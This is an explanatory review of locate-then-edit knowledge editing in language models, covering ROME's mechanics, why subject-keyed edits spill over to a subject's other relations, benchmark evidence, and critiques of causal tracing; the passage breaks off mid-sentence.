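# Why editing one fact about a subject changes other facts about it: "Relation Also Knows" and the limits of subject-based knowledge editing

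## How a fact is edited into a language model through its subject

Knowledge editing alters a small part of a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to change a single fact that the model reproduces. It is attractive mainly because facts often go out of date and retraining a large model takes a lot of computing. One family of methods, called locate-then-edit, first identifies where a model processes a fact and then changes the weights there. The best-known of these methods is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

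Editing a fact through its subject can also change other facts about that subject. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues used the editing method ROME to make the model complete "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of" with "Chinese". The edit also changed the model's completion of "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" from "FC Barcelona" to "Shanghai Shenhua". They call this over-generalizing and attribute it to the fact that ROME intervenes at the subject's name, before the model has processed the relation.

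### Facts, tokens and layers

Knowledge-editing research represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. In "Lionel Messi plays for Barcelona", Messi is the subject, "plays for" the relation and Barcelona the object. A prompt supplies s and r, and the model produces o. An edit changes the model so that it produces a new object, o*, for the same subject and relation.

A model of the GPT type splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT2-XL. Each layer l adds two contributions to the vector h at each position i:

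$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. The term m comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of two weight matrices that works on one position at a time. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position after the last layer. In these models, a token can draw on the tokens before it but not those after it, and most of the argument about subject-based editing depends on that restriction.

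Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of treating an MLP as a memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the training text that activated each one most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, one neuron responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases". In this interpretation, each neuron has a key, which is a pattern that activates it, and a value, which is a vector it adds to the output.

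ROME takes a coarser view and treats the whole second matrix of the MLP, W, as one linear memory. The key k is the full vector of activations that enters W, and the value is the output vector v = Wk. On this assumption, training has fitted W to a very large set of keys K and values V so that WK is as close to V as possible. Editing a fact then means changing the output of W for one key.

### Choosing the place: causal tracing

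That leaves open which of the 48 MLPs to change, and at which token. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, used causal tracing to choose both. The procedure runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose expected completion is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenters store all its internal activations.
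2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses much of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put a single stored activation back in its place, at one token and one layer. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that activation matters.

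Across 1,000 facts that GPT2-XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model forms its prediction there. To separate the effects of the MLPs and attention, Meng and colleagues restored each separately in runs of ten successive layers. At the last subject token, restoring the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6.

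They inferred from this that middle-layer MLPs receive a vector that encodes the subject and return stored properties of that subject, and that attention in higher layers later carries these properties to the end of the prompt. They chose to edit layer 18 of GPT2-XL. The pattern is an average, and some facts depart from it. When the model recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", and the last subject token, "Electric", hardly matters. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same early site in two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. However, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, dispute that tracing shows which layer to edit.

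### The three steps of a ROME edit

ROME first computes the key, k*. It feeds the model short texts that end with the subject's name and records the vector that enters W at the name's last token. None of these texts includes the relation. The text before the name slightly affects the vector, so ROME puts random prefixes before the name and averages the results. The paper reports using 50 prefixes in its main text but 20 in its appendix. Without any prefix, the overall score on the paper's benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

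The second step finds the value, v*. No weights change at this stage. ROME replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z and adjusts z by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\log P_z(o^* \mid s, r) \; + \; \lambda \, D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid \text{“}s\text{ is a”}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{“}s\text{ is a”})\big)$$

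Here P is the original model's prediction and P with the subscript z is its prediction with the trial vector in place. The first term, which ROME also averages over random prefixes, favors a vector that makes the new object likely. The second term penalizes differences between the model's predictions for the prompt "[subject] is a" with and without the trial vector, so after an edit to Messi's language, the model should still describe him as a footballer. Only this term protects the model's other knowledge about the subject, and it uses just one prompt. Meng and colleagues found that it sometimes failed. After they edited GPT2-XL to attribute the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

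The third step writes the pair (k*, v*) into the matrix. ROME looks for the new matrix Ŵ that disturbs the stored pairs least, in the sense of squared error, while returning v* exactly when k* comes in:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k^* = v^*$$

This has a closed solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{T}k^*}$$

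The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired value and the value W currently returns. The matrix C = KKᵀ records which directions the model's keys usually occupy. The training keys are unavailable, so the method estimates C from 100,000 activation vectors collected on Wikipedia text. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

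Multiplying Ŵ by an arbitrary key k makes the reach of the edit visible:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v^* - Wk^*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k^{*T}C^{-1}k}{k^{*T}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The edit makes the same change to the matrix's output for every input, scaled by a number α that depends on how closely the input's key resembles k*. For k* itself, α is 1.

MEMIT, introduced by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), keeps the key at the last subject token but writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J). According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME requires the new key-value pair to hold exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error on the new and old pairs together. Most newer editors still use the last subject token. Liu, Liu and colleagues take the key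 from it in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) and describe this as the choice that works best in practice.

### Why the key ignores the relation

The prompts "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of" and "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" are identical up to the end of the name. Since no token can attend to later ones, the vectors at the last token of "Messi" are also the same in every layer. The key that enters the edited matrix there is therefore identical, and so is the value that comes out. The relation influences a ROME edit only in the second step, where it shapes v*, and does not affect when the model uses v*. *ALOE* (2026), a later proposal for an editor, distinguishes the write problem (what to store) from the address problem (which internal states should receive it). ROME's write depends on both the subject and the relation, but its address depends only on the subject.

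Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) tested this in *MEMIT-Merge* by measuring the average distance between keys in batches of sentences. For sentences with the same subject, the distance was zero in every layer. They also showed that installing several facts about one subject would require the matrix to return different values for one key, which no matrix can do. Using MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 edits in a batch, they got a success rate of 99% when all the subjects differed and 38% when every fact was about a man called John Smith.

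The argument has an exception when relation words come before the subject, as in Liu and colleagues' example "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is". Here the name's tokens can attend to "mother tongue", and the key may carry some trace of it. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared keys for the same fact phrased as a statement, a question and an instruction, and found average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. Keys for different subjects had an average similarity of 0.04. This evidence is indirect because the comparison varied the wording of a fact and not the relation, but it suggests that the subject dominates the key even when other words come first.

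The argument also depends on one-way attention. Masked diffusion models fill in blanked-out text using context from both sides, so later positions can influence the state at the last subject token, as Park and Jo note.

### An example in two dimensions

Real keys have thousands of components, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out of the formula. Suppose the edited subject has the key k* = (1, 0), W currently returns (0.2, 0.5) for it, and the second step has produced the new value v* = (1.0, 0.1). The gap is then (0.8, −0.4). The edit replaces the first column of W, (0.2, 0.5), with (1.0, 0.1) and leaves the second column unchanged. For any other key, α is the key's first component.

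| Input to the edited matrix | Key | α | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited subject, edited relation | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.8, −0.4) |
| Edited subject, any other relation placed after the name | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.8, −0.4) |
| A second subject with a partly similar key | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.48, −0.24) |
| A third subject with a perpendicular key | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

If the subject is Messi, the prompts about his club and his language both receive (1.0, 0.1) at his name. Other footballers receive part of the change or none of it, depending on their keys.

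Liu, Si and colleagues propose setting C to the identity in real edits, arguing that the keys of different subjects are almost perpendicular anyway. If we take the similarities they report at face value and assume keys of equal length, a different subject would receive about 4% of the change and a reworded prompt about the same subject around 90%. The design therefore carries the new fact over to paraphrases and leaves other subjects mostly unchanged. But at the edited matrix, it cannot distinguish one relation of the subject from another.

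### From a shared value to a wrong answer

The edited model might still get Messi's club right. The edited MLP outputs an intermediate vector, which many more layers process before the model answers. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a subject's vector normally carries many attributes at once, yet an unedited model gives the club when the prompt is about the club. Later layers have access to the relation, so they could in principle extract only the attribute relevant to the prompt from the new value and still recover the correct club.

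There is evidence that attention selects attributes in this way. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that when an attention layer's output ranked the correct attribute first among all tokens, the same attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. But the selection is imperfect. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) extract attributes from the subject even when the prompt concerns a different kind of attribute. An edit may make this worse, since *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that some heads give the edited subject too much weight.

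ROME searches for any v* that makes "Chinese" likely after "native speaker of". Both a vector that changes only Messi's language and one that marks him as Chinese in general would satisfy that search, and the broader vector would produce answers like Shanghai Shenhua. The formula allows either vector, so experiments are needed to determine whether later layers keep a subject's other facts separate from the edited one.

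## Tests of edited models: how far an edit spreads to other relations

The simplest way to check whether an edit changes a subject's other facts is to question the edited model about them. CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues introduced with ROME, does not include such questions. Each of its 21,919 records replaces a true fact with a false one, and its specificity test covers other subjects with the same relation. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, the test might include a question about where the Louvre is, but not one about who designed the Eiffel Tower.

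### Relation specificity on CounterFact

Liu and colleagues supplemented CounterFact with prompts about the edited subject's other relations. They sorted the subjects into people, locations, organizations and products, and wrote several prompts by hand for each type, using only relations that never appear in CounterFact. For each prompt they took the unedited model's top answer, o₂, as the reference. The edited model passes if it still prefers that answer to the newly installed object:

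$$P(o_2 \mid s, r_2) > P(o^* \mid s, r_2)$$

Here r₂ is the other relation, and the pass rate is the relation specificity score. An unedited model always scores 100%, because o₂ is defined as the model's own most likely answer before editing. Since o₂ may be false, the score measures change rather than accuracy.

The rule is also lenient. Suppose an edit that changes Messi's native language to Chinese also changes his club to Shanghai Shenhua. The model still passes if it gives "FC Barcelona" a higher probability than "Chinese". Every failure involves a changed top answer, but the rule misses changes like this one, so the failure rate is a minimum estimate of how many answers an edit alters.

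The table gives the results in percent. PMET, a method related to ROME, optimizes the attention and MLP outputs together when it computes the new value. Liu and colleagues adjusted PMET to edit a single layer.

| Model | Edits tested | Relation specificity, ROME | Relation specificity, PMET | Subject specificity, unedited | Subject specificity, ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 10,000 | 41.1 | 47.6 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
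| GPT-J | 2,000 | 48.5 | 55.6 | 83.7 | 79.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1,000 | 53.6 | not tested | 81.2 | 77.4 |

After ROME edited GPT2-XL, the new object overtook the original answer on about 59% of the prompts about other relations. The same edits lowered subject specificity, which CounterFact's original test measures, by less than three points, so that test alone would have made ROME's edits look precise. We would expect this contrast because ROME's key is based on the subject.

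MEMIT scored 61.3% on relation specificity over 1,000 GPT2-XL edits, but its edits were weaker. It carried the new fact over to 79.5% of paraphrases, compared with 96.4% for ROME in the main experiment. Constrained fine-tuning, which trains the model on the new fact while limiting how far the weights can move, is an extreme case. On Llama-2, its relation specificity was 99.7%, but its efficacy was only 24.2%. An editor that did nothing would score 100% on relation specificity, so the metric is informative only alongside efficacy and generalization.

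### Who measured the effect first

Cohen, Biran and colleagues measured over-generalizing in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), a year before Liu and colleagues presented it as their own discovery. The paper introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits, which draws on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covers 54 relations. It contains 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. For each relation, the researchers listed by hand the other relations that depend on it. The test for relation specificity, one of the benchmark's six criteria, uses only relations outside that list.

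Cohen and colleagues kept only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so the baseline is again 100%. The edited model then generated up to 20 tokens, and passed if they included the correct answer. On GPT2-XL, ROME scored 37.6% and MEMIT 39.1%, averaged over the three groups of facts. For popular subjects, they scored 18.5% and 24.3%. Because this test uses generated text, it shows that the effect does not depend on comparing the probabilities of two chosen answers.

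Two other studies from 2023, by Yao and colleagues and by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, may have provided evidence earlier than RippleEdits. Wang and colleagues credit them with showing that specificity can worsen when the edited subject appears in the prompt. However, the test that later researchers adopted from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues is somewhat different, because it places the new fact before a question about another subject.

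Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of specificity on the same edits, so their results show how much the two differ. RippleEdits does not allow this comparison because it leaves out subject specificity. Liu and colleagues also proposed an explanation based on the position of the edit, and designed an editor around that explanation.

### Results from other benchmarks

Wang and colleagues combined CounterFact with a second collection of counterfactual edits to obtain 1,683 facts. Their test compares the probability of the new object with that of the true answer, not with that of the model's earlier answer, so an unedited model can fail. The table shows the percentage of prompts passed.

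| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 79.7 | 11.9 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.7 | 29.4 | 17.4 | 19.8 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 83.8 | 15.1 | 35.2 | 12.3 |

After being edited with ROME, GPT-J gave the new object an average probability of 48.4% on these prompts, compared with 3.3% for the true answer. The results for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, suggest that larger models also have this problem.

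*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise with a benchmark called EVOKE. Its 458 prompts about other relations come from the popular subjects in RippleEdits. EVOKE labels this test "Subject Specificity", the reverse of Liu and colleagues' usage. Besides a pass rate, the paper reports the average probability the model assigns to the new object, which should be close to zero on these prompts. ROME raised it from 0.6% to 54.2% on GPT-J, from 0.5% to 35.4% on GPT2-XL and from 0.7% to 21.8% on Llama-2 7B. MEMIT raised it to 33.5% on GPT-J, 22.7% on GPT2-XL and 39.1% on Llama-2 7B. When the prompt kept the relation but named a different subject, ROME raised the probability on GPT-J only from 0.3% to 2.5%.

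Zhang and colleagues built a stricter test, FINE-KED, for their work on disentangling knowledge representations. It pairs each of 3,085 edits with one other fact about the same subject, and the model passes only if its top answer is the correct object. The methods tested also include AlphaEdit, a newer method that restricts the weight change to directions that should leave a broad sample of stored knowledge unaffected. On Llama 3 8B, the pass rate fell from 80.9% before editing to 53.0% with ROME, 61.5% with MEMIT and 65.6% with AlphaEdit. On GPT-J, it fell from 87.6% to 50.3%, 59.7% and 57.2%, respectively.

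AlphaEdit's constraint thus left much of the problem in place. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the constraint protecting knowledge broadly, without singling out other facts about the edited subject. The shared key may also contribute. If the matrix must return a new value for Messi's key, protecting other subjects' keys does not restore the old value for questions about his club.

*Causal Path Alignment* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the group behind the original test, extended that test to Qwen2.5, a newer family of models. On the 7-billion-parameter version, relation specificity was 70.7% with ROME, 64.7% with MEMIT and 65.0% with AlphaEdit. On the 14-billion-parameter version, it was 56.9% with ROME and 66.7% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit scored 41.2% on GPT2-XL and 60.4% on GPT-J. Even with the higher scores on the smaller Qwen model, the new object displaced the original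 answer on about three prompts in ten.

### Why the scores differ so much

All of these benchmarks include ROME on GPT-J, yet the pass rates after editing range from 7% to 50%.

| Test | Condition for a pass | Unedited GPT-J (%) | After ROME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, CounterFact | Original top answer is likelier than o* | 100 | 48.5 |
| Cohen and colleagues, RippleEdits, random facts | Correct answer appears in the generated text | 100 | 39.4 |
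| Wang and colleagues | True answer is likelier than o* | 79.7 | 11.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, EVOKE | True answer is likelier than o* | 80.3 | 6.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, FINE-KED | Correct answer is the top answer | 87.6 | 50.3 |

These figures are not directly comparable. FINE-KED has a stricter condition than EVOKE but a much higher pass rate, probably because the unedited model recalled FINE-KED's facts more reliably. In EVOKE, unedited GPT-J gave the correct answer an average probability of only 7%, so the new object's probability had to rise only modestly to overtake it. Llama-2 gave the correct answer an average probability of 42%, and its pass rate after a ROME edit was much higher than GPT-J's, at 45.6%.

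Scores also depend on the choice of facts and settings. RippleEdits excludes failed edits, while the other benchmarks report efficacy separately. For EVOKE, the researchers loosened a limit on the size of MEMIT's edits to GPT2-XL because many had failed at the usual setting. More edits then succeeded, but their side effects may also have increased. Even repeated runs of the same test give different results. ROME's relation specificity on GPT2-XL was 41.1% in Liu and colleagues' first paper and 45.7% in the follow-up, and on GPT-J it was 48.5% and then 52.8%. A difference of a few points between editors in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

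The benchmarks also disagree on which editor is safest. MEMIT did better than ROME on Llama 3 in FINE-KED but worse in Wang and colleagues' test. Within each benchmark, however, both editors always reduced the pass rate substantially. This agreement is good evidence for the effect, although the benchmarks are not fully independent. EVOKE reuses prompts from RippleEdits, and FINE-KED selects its subjects the same way RippleEdits does.

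### Which other facts should change

Some of these changes may be correct. A person with a different mother may also have different siblings, aunts and uncles. If Messi moves to another team, his league and country of residence may change. RippleEdits treats such consequences as changes a good edit should make, and tests them separately under the name "logical generalization".

Other connections are weaker. In Wang and colleagues' example, an edit changes the chemist Carl Bosch's citizenship from German to Canadian. The edited model could reasonably answer that he was born in Canada, but its answer about his gender should not change. Liu and colleagues' Messi example is open to a similar objection, because a footballer whose native language is Chinese is more likely than most to play for a Chinese club.

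The objection applies less to their scores than to their example, because the model fails the prompt about Messi's club only if it assigns a higher probability to "Chinese" than to "FC Barcelona". Inferring Messi's club from his language might reasonably give a Chinese club, but not a language. Wang and colleagues report errors of the same kind, such as "The color of Eiffel Tower is New York", which is wrong regardless of which facts one thinks depend on others.

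The objection is stronger when both relations take the same type of object. If an edit makes the footballer Marco Reus a citizen of Britain, "Britain" would be a reasonable answer when the model is asked where he lives. Liu and colleagues describe no filter for such pairs, so some of the answers they count as failures may be defensible. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove test questions related to the edit, and ROME still reduced GPT-J's score to 11.9%. EVOKE is also meant to include only questions whose correct answer is unrelated to the new object.

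FINE-KED is more likely to count a reasonable inference as a failure, because a model fails whenever its top answer changes from the correct one. One edit makes Muhammad al-Jawad the father of the American politician Mitch McConnell, and the test question asks for McConnell's country of citizenship. A model that revised its answer might be making a plausible inference. The benchmark groups its questions by how closely the edited and tested relations are connected, as rated by another language model. With ROME on Llama 3, the pass rate fell by about 34 points for the most closely related pairs and 24 points for the least related. On GPT-J, it fell by 44 and 33 points. Legitimate inference could explain part of the difference between the groups, but it is unlikely to explain the large losses on the least related pairs.

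Results on RippleEdits give two further reasons to doubt that the edited models are reasoning about consequences. On GPT2-XL, ROME scored only 26.5% on logical generalization, which tests the changes that follow from an edit, so it often failed to change facts that should have changed. It also altered facts that should have stayed the same.

The second reason is that other relations changed less when models received the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", with no change to their weights. On the questions about popular subjects' other relations, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 78.0% with the prompt and 20.6% with ROME. GPT-NeoX scored 74.4% and 50.8%. The comparison is rough, because Cohen and colleagues scored each method only on its own successful edits. Still, if the new facts themselves required most of the revisions, supplying them in the prompt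 should have caused similar changes. Most of the spillover therefore seems to come from the way ROME installs a fact.

### Editing several facts about one subject

Most of these tests change one fact about a subject at a time, but a single real event can require several edits. A footballer's transfer, for example, may change his club, league and country of residence, and an editing method that does not infer these consequences needs a separate edit for each.

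Zhang and colleagues tested this with FINE-KED, using 605 cases in which they could edit up to eight facts about the same subject together. ROME performed much worse as the number of edits rose. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also preserved fewer of the subject's other facts than the editor Zhang and colleagues designed for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to conflicts between relations that share one subject representation. This explanation fits the earlier finding that MEMIT's success rate collapsed when every edit in a batch concerned the same man.

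## Tracing the relation inside the model, and whether location tells you where to edit

Liu and colleagues studied unedited models to find the cause of over-generalizing. They wanted to find the token and layers where a model processes the relation, and compare that location with the one ROME edits. To do this, they used causal tracing and decoded the model's internal vectors into words.

### Corrupting the relation instead of the subject

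Liu and colleagues followed Meng and colleagues' tracing procedure but added the noise to the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. The table shows how much of the original object's probability was recovered by restoring an activation, in percentage points averaged over all layers. The GPT2-XL figures come from 1,000 facts.

| Position | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation words before the subject | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
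| First subject token | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Middle subject tokens | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Last subject token | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| First relation token | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Middle relation tokens | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Last relation token | 2.23 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

In the two GPT models, the last relation token has at least 37 times the effect of any other position. These effects are averaged over layers, so they can't be compared with the peak values that Meng and colleagues reported for the subject. The influential MLPs at the last relation token range from early to middle-late layers, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the model processes the relation there over a long series of layers.

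### Decoding the last relation token

To see what the vector at this token contains, Liu and colleagues applied the model's output layer to it at each intermediate layer, which ranks every token in the vocabulary. For the prompt "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the top tokens at layer 15 of GPT2-XL include "English", "color" and "flu". At layer 35 they include "English", "Arabic", "Sanskrit" and "Hindi".

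They summarized such rankings with the attributes rate. For each relation they collected 200 attributes from Wikidata, such as names of languages for "is a native speaker of". The rate at layer l is the share of the 50 top-ranked tokens, T, that appear in the relation's list, A:

$$AR^{(l)} = \frac{|T^{(l)} \cap A_r|}{|T^{(l)}|}$$

The measure comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, which applied it to subjects using words from Wikipedia passages about them. In that paper, the rate at the last subject token approached 50% in the upper layers.

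At the last relation token of GPT2-XL, the attributes rate for relations rose from the first layer to about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues then cancelled the contributions of either the MLPs or attention at that token, and the rate at layer 48 fell much further without the MLPs. The correct object also ranked higher as the attributes rate rose. Across layers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 in GPT2-XL and 0.73 in GPT-J, where 1 means that they rise in exactly the same order.

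Liu and colleagues infer that MLPs gather attributes of the right kind at the last relation token, and that the model then extracts the object from among them. They think ROME over-generalizes because it edits GPT2-XL at an earlier layer and token, before this process is complete.

With one-way attention, an edit at the subject's name can't depend on a relation that comes after it, so that part of the argument doesn't need tracing. The tracing measurements matter for the further claim that the model processes the relation at its last token, and that this token is therefore a better place to edit.

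### Problems with the measurements

Liu and colleagues note that the last relation token is also the last token of the prompt. The model produces its answer from that position, so restoring activations there should help recover the answer no matter which tokens the noise corrupted. Meng and colleagues found a strong effect at the end of the prompt when they corrupted the subject.

The large effect at the last relation token seems to depend more on the token's position at the end of the prompt than on the words that express the relation. In "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", the last relation token is "is", while the words that identify the relation come before the name. In the GPT models, relation words before the subject have an effect of only 0.03 points. A prompt with unrelated words after the relation would help to separate the effect of position from the effect of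 the relation words.

The spread of the effect over layers is better evidence for Liu and colleagues' claim, because a pure readout effect should appear mainly in the last layers. But the last relation token is one of the noisy tokens, so restoring its early activations may partly just undo the noise.

In Llama-2, the last relation token still ranks first, but its effect is only 0.06 percentage points. The noise may have done little damage, or no single activation may have been able to repair it. Either way, the result only weakly supports the idea of a decisive site in that model.

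The correlations do not show that the model extracts the object from the relation's attributes. Liu and colleagues calculated them from averages for each layer, and any two quantities that rise steadily through the layers will correlate strongly. A model that is about to name a language should also rank many languages highly, however it arrived at the right one. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* warns that the decoding method is approximate, especially in early layers, so some of the rise may reflect vectors becoming easier to decode.

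### Other accounts of how models process relations

Liu and colleagues say they were the first to study the factual information a model recalls from a relation, but several earlier studies examined much of the same topic.

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, had already corrupted relation tokens in GPT2-XL, using 1,207 factual statements. Restoring internal states had strong effects in the last layers at the final token, in early layers at the corrupted relation tokens, and in middle attention layers at the last corrupted token. They then repeated the restoration while holding either the MLPs or attention at their corrupted values. Holding attention fixed made a marked difference in layers 10 to 20, so they concluded that these attention layers store knowledge about relations. But information can only move between tokens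 through attention, so these layers could be moving information about relations rather than storing it.

Their later paper, *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024), reports the same tracing pattern from the same number of statements, so it adds little independent evidence. It also tests relation edits, which change how the model completes prompts such as "The relation between Lyon and Beirut is". With ROME on GPT-J, these edits succeeded in every case, but only 31% of the time when the prompt gave the subject and relation and asked for the object. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that models store relations and entities separately. A simpler explanation is that naming a relation and naming an object are different tasks, and training on one need not carry over to the other.

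*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* blocked attention from the last token to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking attention to the subject reduced it by up to 60%. The critical layers for the relation came before those for the subject, regardless of which appeared first in the prompt. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that the end of the prompt holds information about the relation. But the same study found that attention supplied the answer more often than MLPs did. In GPT-2, an attention layer's top-ranked token matched the model's final answer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers.

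These findings are compatible if MLPs mainly supply the category and attention supplies the particular answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (February 2024), which predates Liu and colleagues' paper, describes such a division in Pythia-2.8b. Some attention heads attend to the relation and promote many attributes of the right kind, regardless of the subject. MLPs at the final token do much the same, without favoring the correct attribute. Other heads attend to the subject and promote attributes associated with it. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", the relation promotes sports in general, while the subject promotes basketball, the NBA and the Lakers. The model answers "basketball" because both promote it.

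This makes Liu and colleagues' claim to be first too broad, but their paper does add a layer-by-layer measure of relation attributes and uses it to choose where to edit.

The additive account also suggests how an edit at the subject could spread to other facts. If ROME makes Messi's vector promote Chinese things in general, and a question about his club promotes football clubs, then both promote a Chinese club such as Shanghai Shenhua. If the edit promotes "Chinese" strongly enough, it could outweigh the relation and produce an answer that isn't a club. This explanation is inferred from unedited models, but it matches both kinds of error in the behavioral tests.

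Later work supports the idea that models have some components that handle relations regardless of the subject. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied 12 relations in Llama-2. For each relation, they ranked MLP neurons by how well their activity distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about others, and switched off the top 3,000, which is fewer than 0.4% of the MLP neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell for most relations, even on facts about subjects that were not used to select the neurons, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

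Most of these neurons were in the middle layers. The relations were poorly separated, though. The sets for "mother" and "father" shared 2,053 neurons, and switching off one relation's neurons sometimes improved the model's answers about another. The study averaged each neuron's activity over all tokens in a prompt, so it does not show that the last relation token has a special role.

The balance between attention and MLPs may also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall at the last subject token. Park and Jo's tracing of Qwen2.5-7B also locates recall at that token, but the attention finding casts doubt on the assumption that MLPs contribute most there.

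### Whether tracing predicts where edits succeed

Knowing accurately where a model processes a fact might not tell you where to edit it. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J with 652 facts that the model recalled correctly. They traced each fact, then edited it with ROME at each of nine layers separately. They scored each edit mainly by how much it raised the new object's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

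The strength of the tracing effect at a layer for a particular fact is a poor predictor of whether editing that fact there will succeed. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

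ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer. That leaves little for tracing to explain elsewhere. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Results were similar when they scored paraphrases or other subjects, and when they traced only the last subject token.

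One suggestion is that information builds up gradually over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. Tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact during a particular run, but not necessarily where changing the weights would work best.

This criticism applies to Liu and colleagues as well as to Meng and colleagues. Liu and colleagues reject the subject-centered account of recall, but they use the same tracing method to choose their own token position. They choose the layer mainly by where the attributes rate levels off. Hase and colleagues did not test that criterion, but it rests on the same assumption that information should be changed where the model processes it.

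But their results do not show that the last relation token is a bad place to edit, because they compared layers rather than token positions and did not measure relation specificity. They credit tracing with helping to reveal the importance of the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Evidence for editing at the last relation token has to come from edits made there, including their side effects.

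### How the wording of a prompt changes the location

A location is less useful as a guide to editing if it moves when the same fact appears in different words. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a paper presenting a tool for inspecting edits, give an example from GPT2-XL. They traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three prompts:

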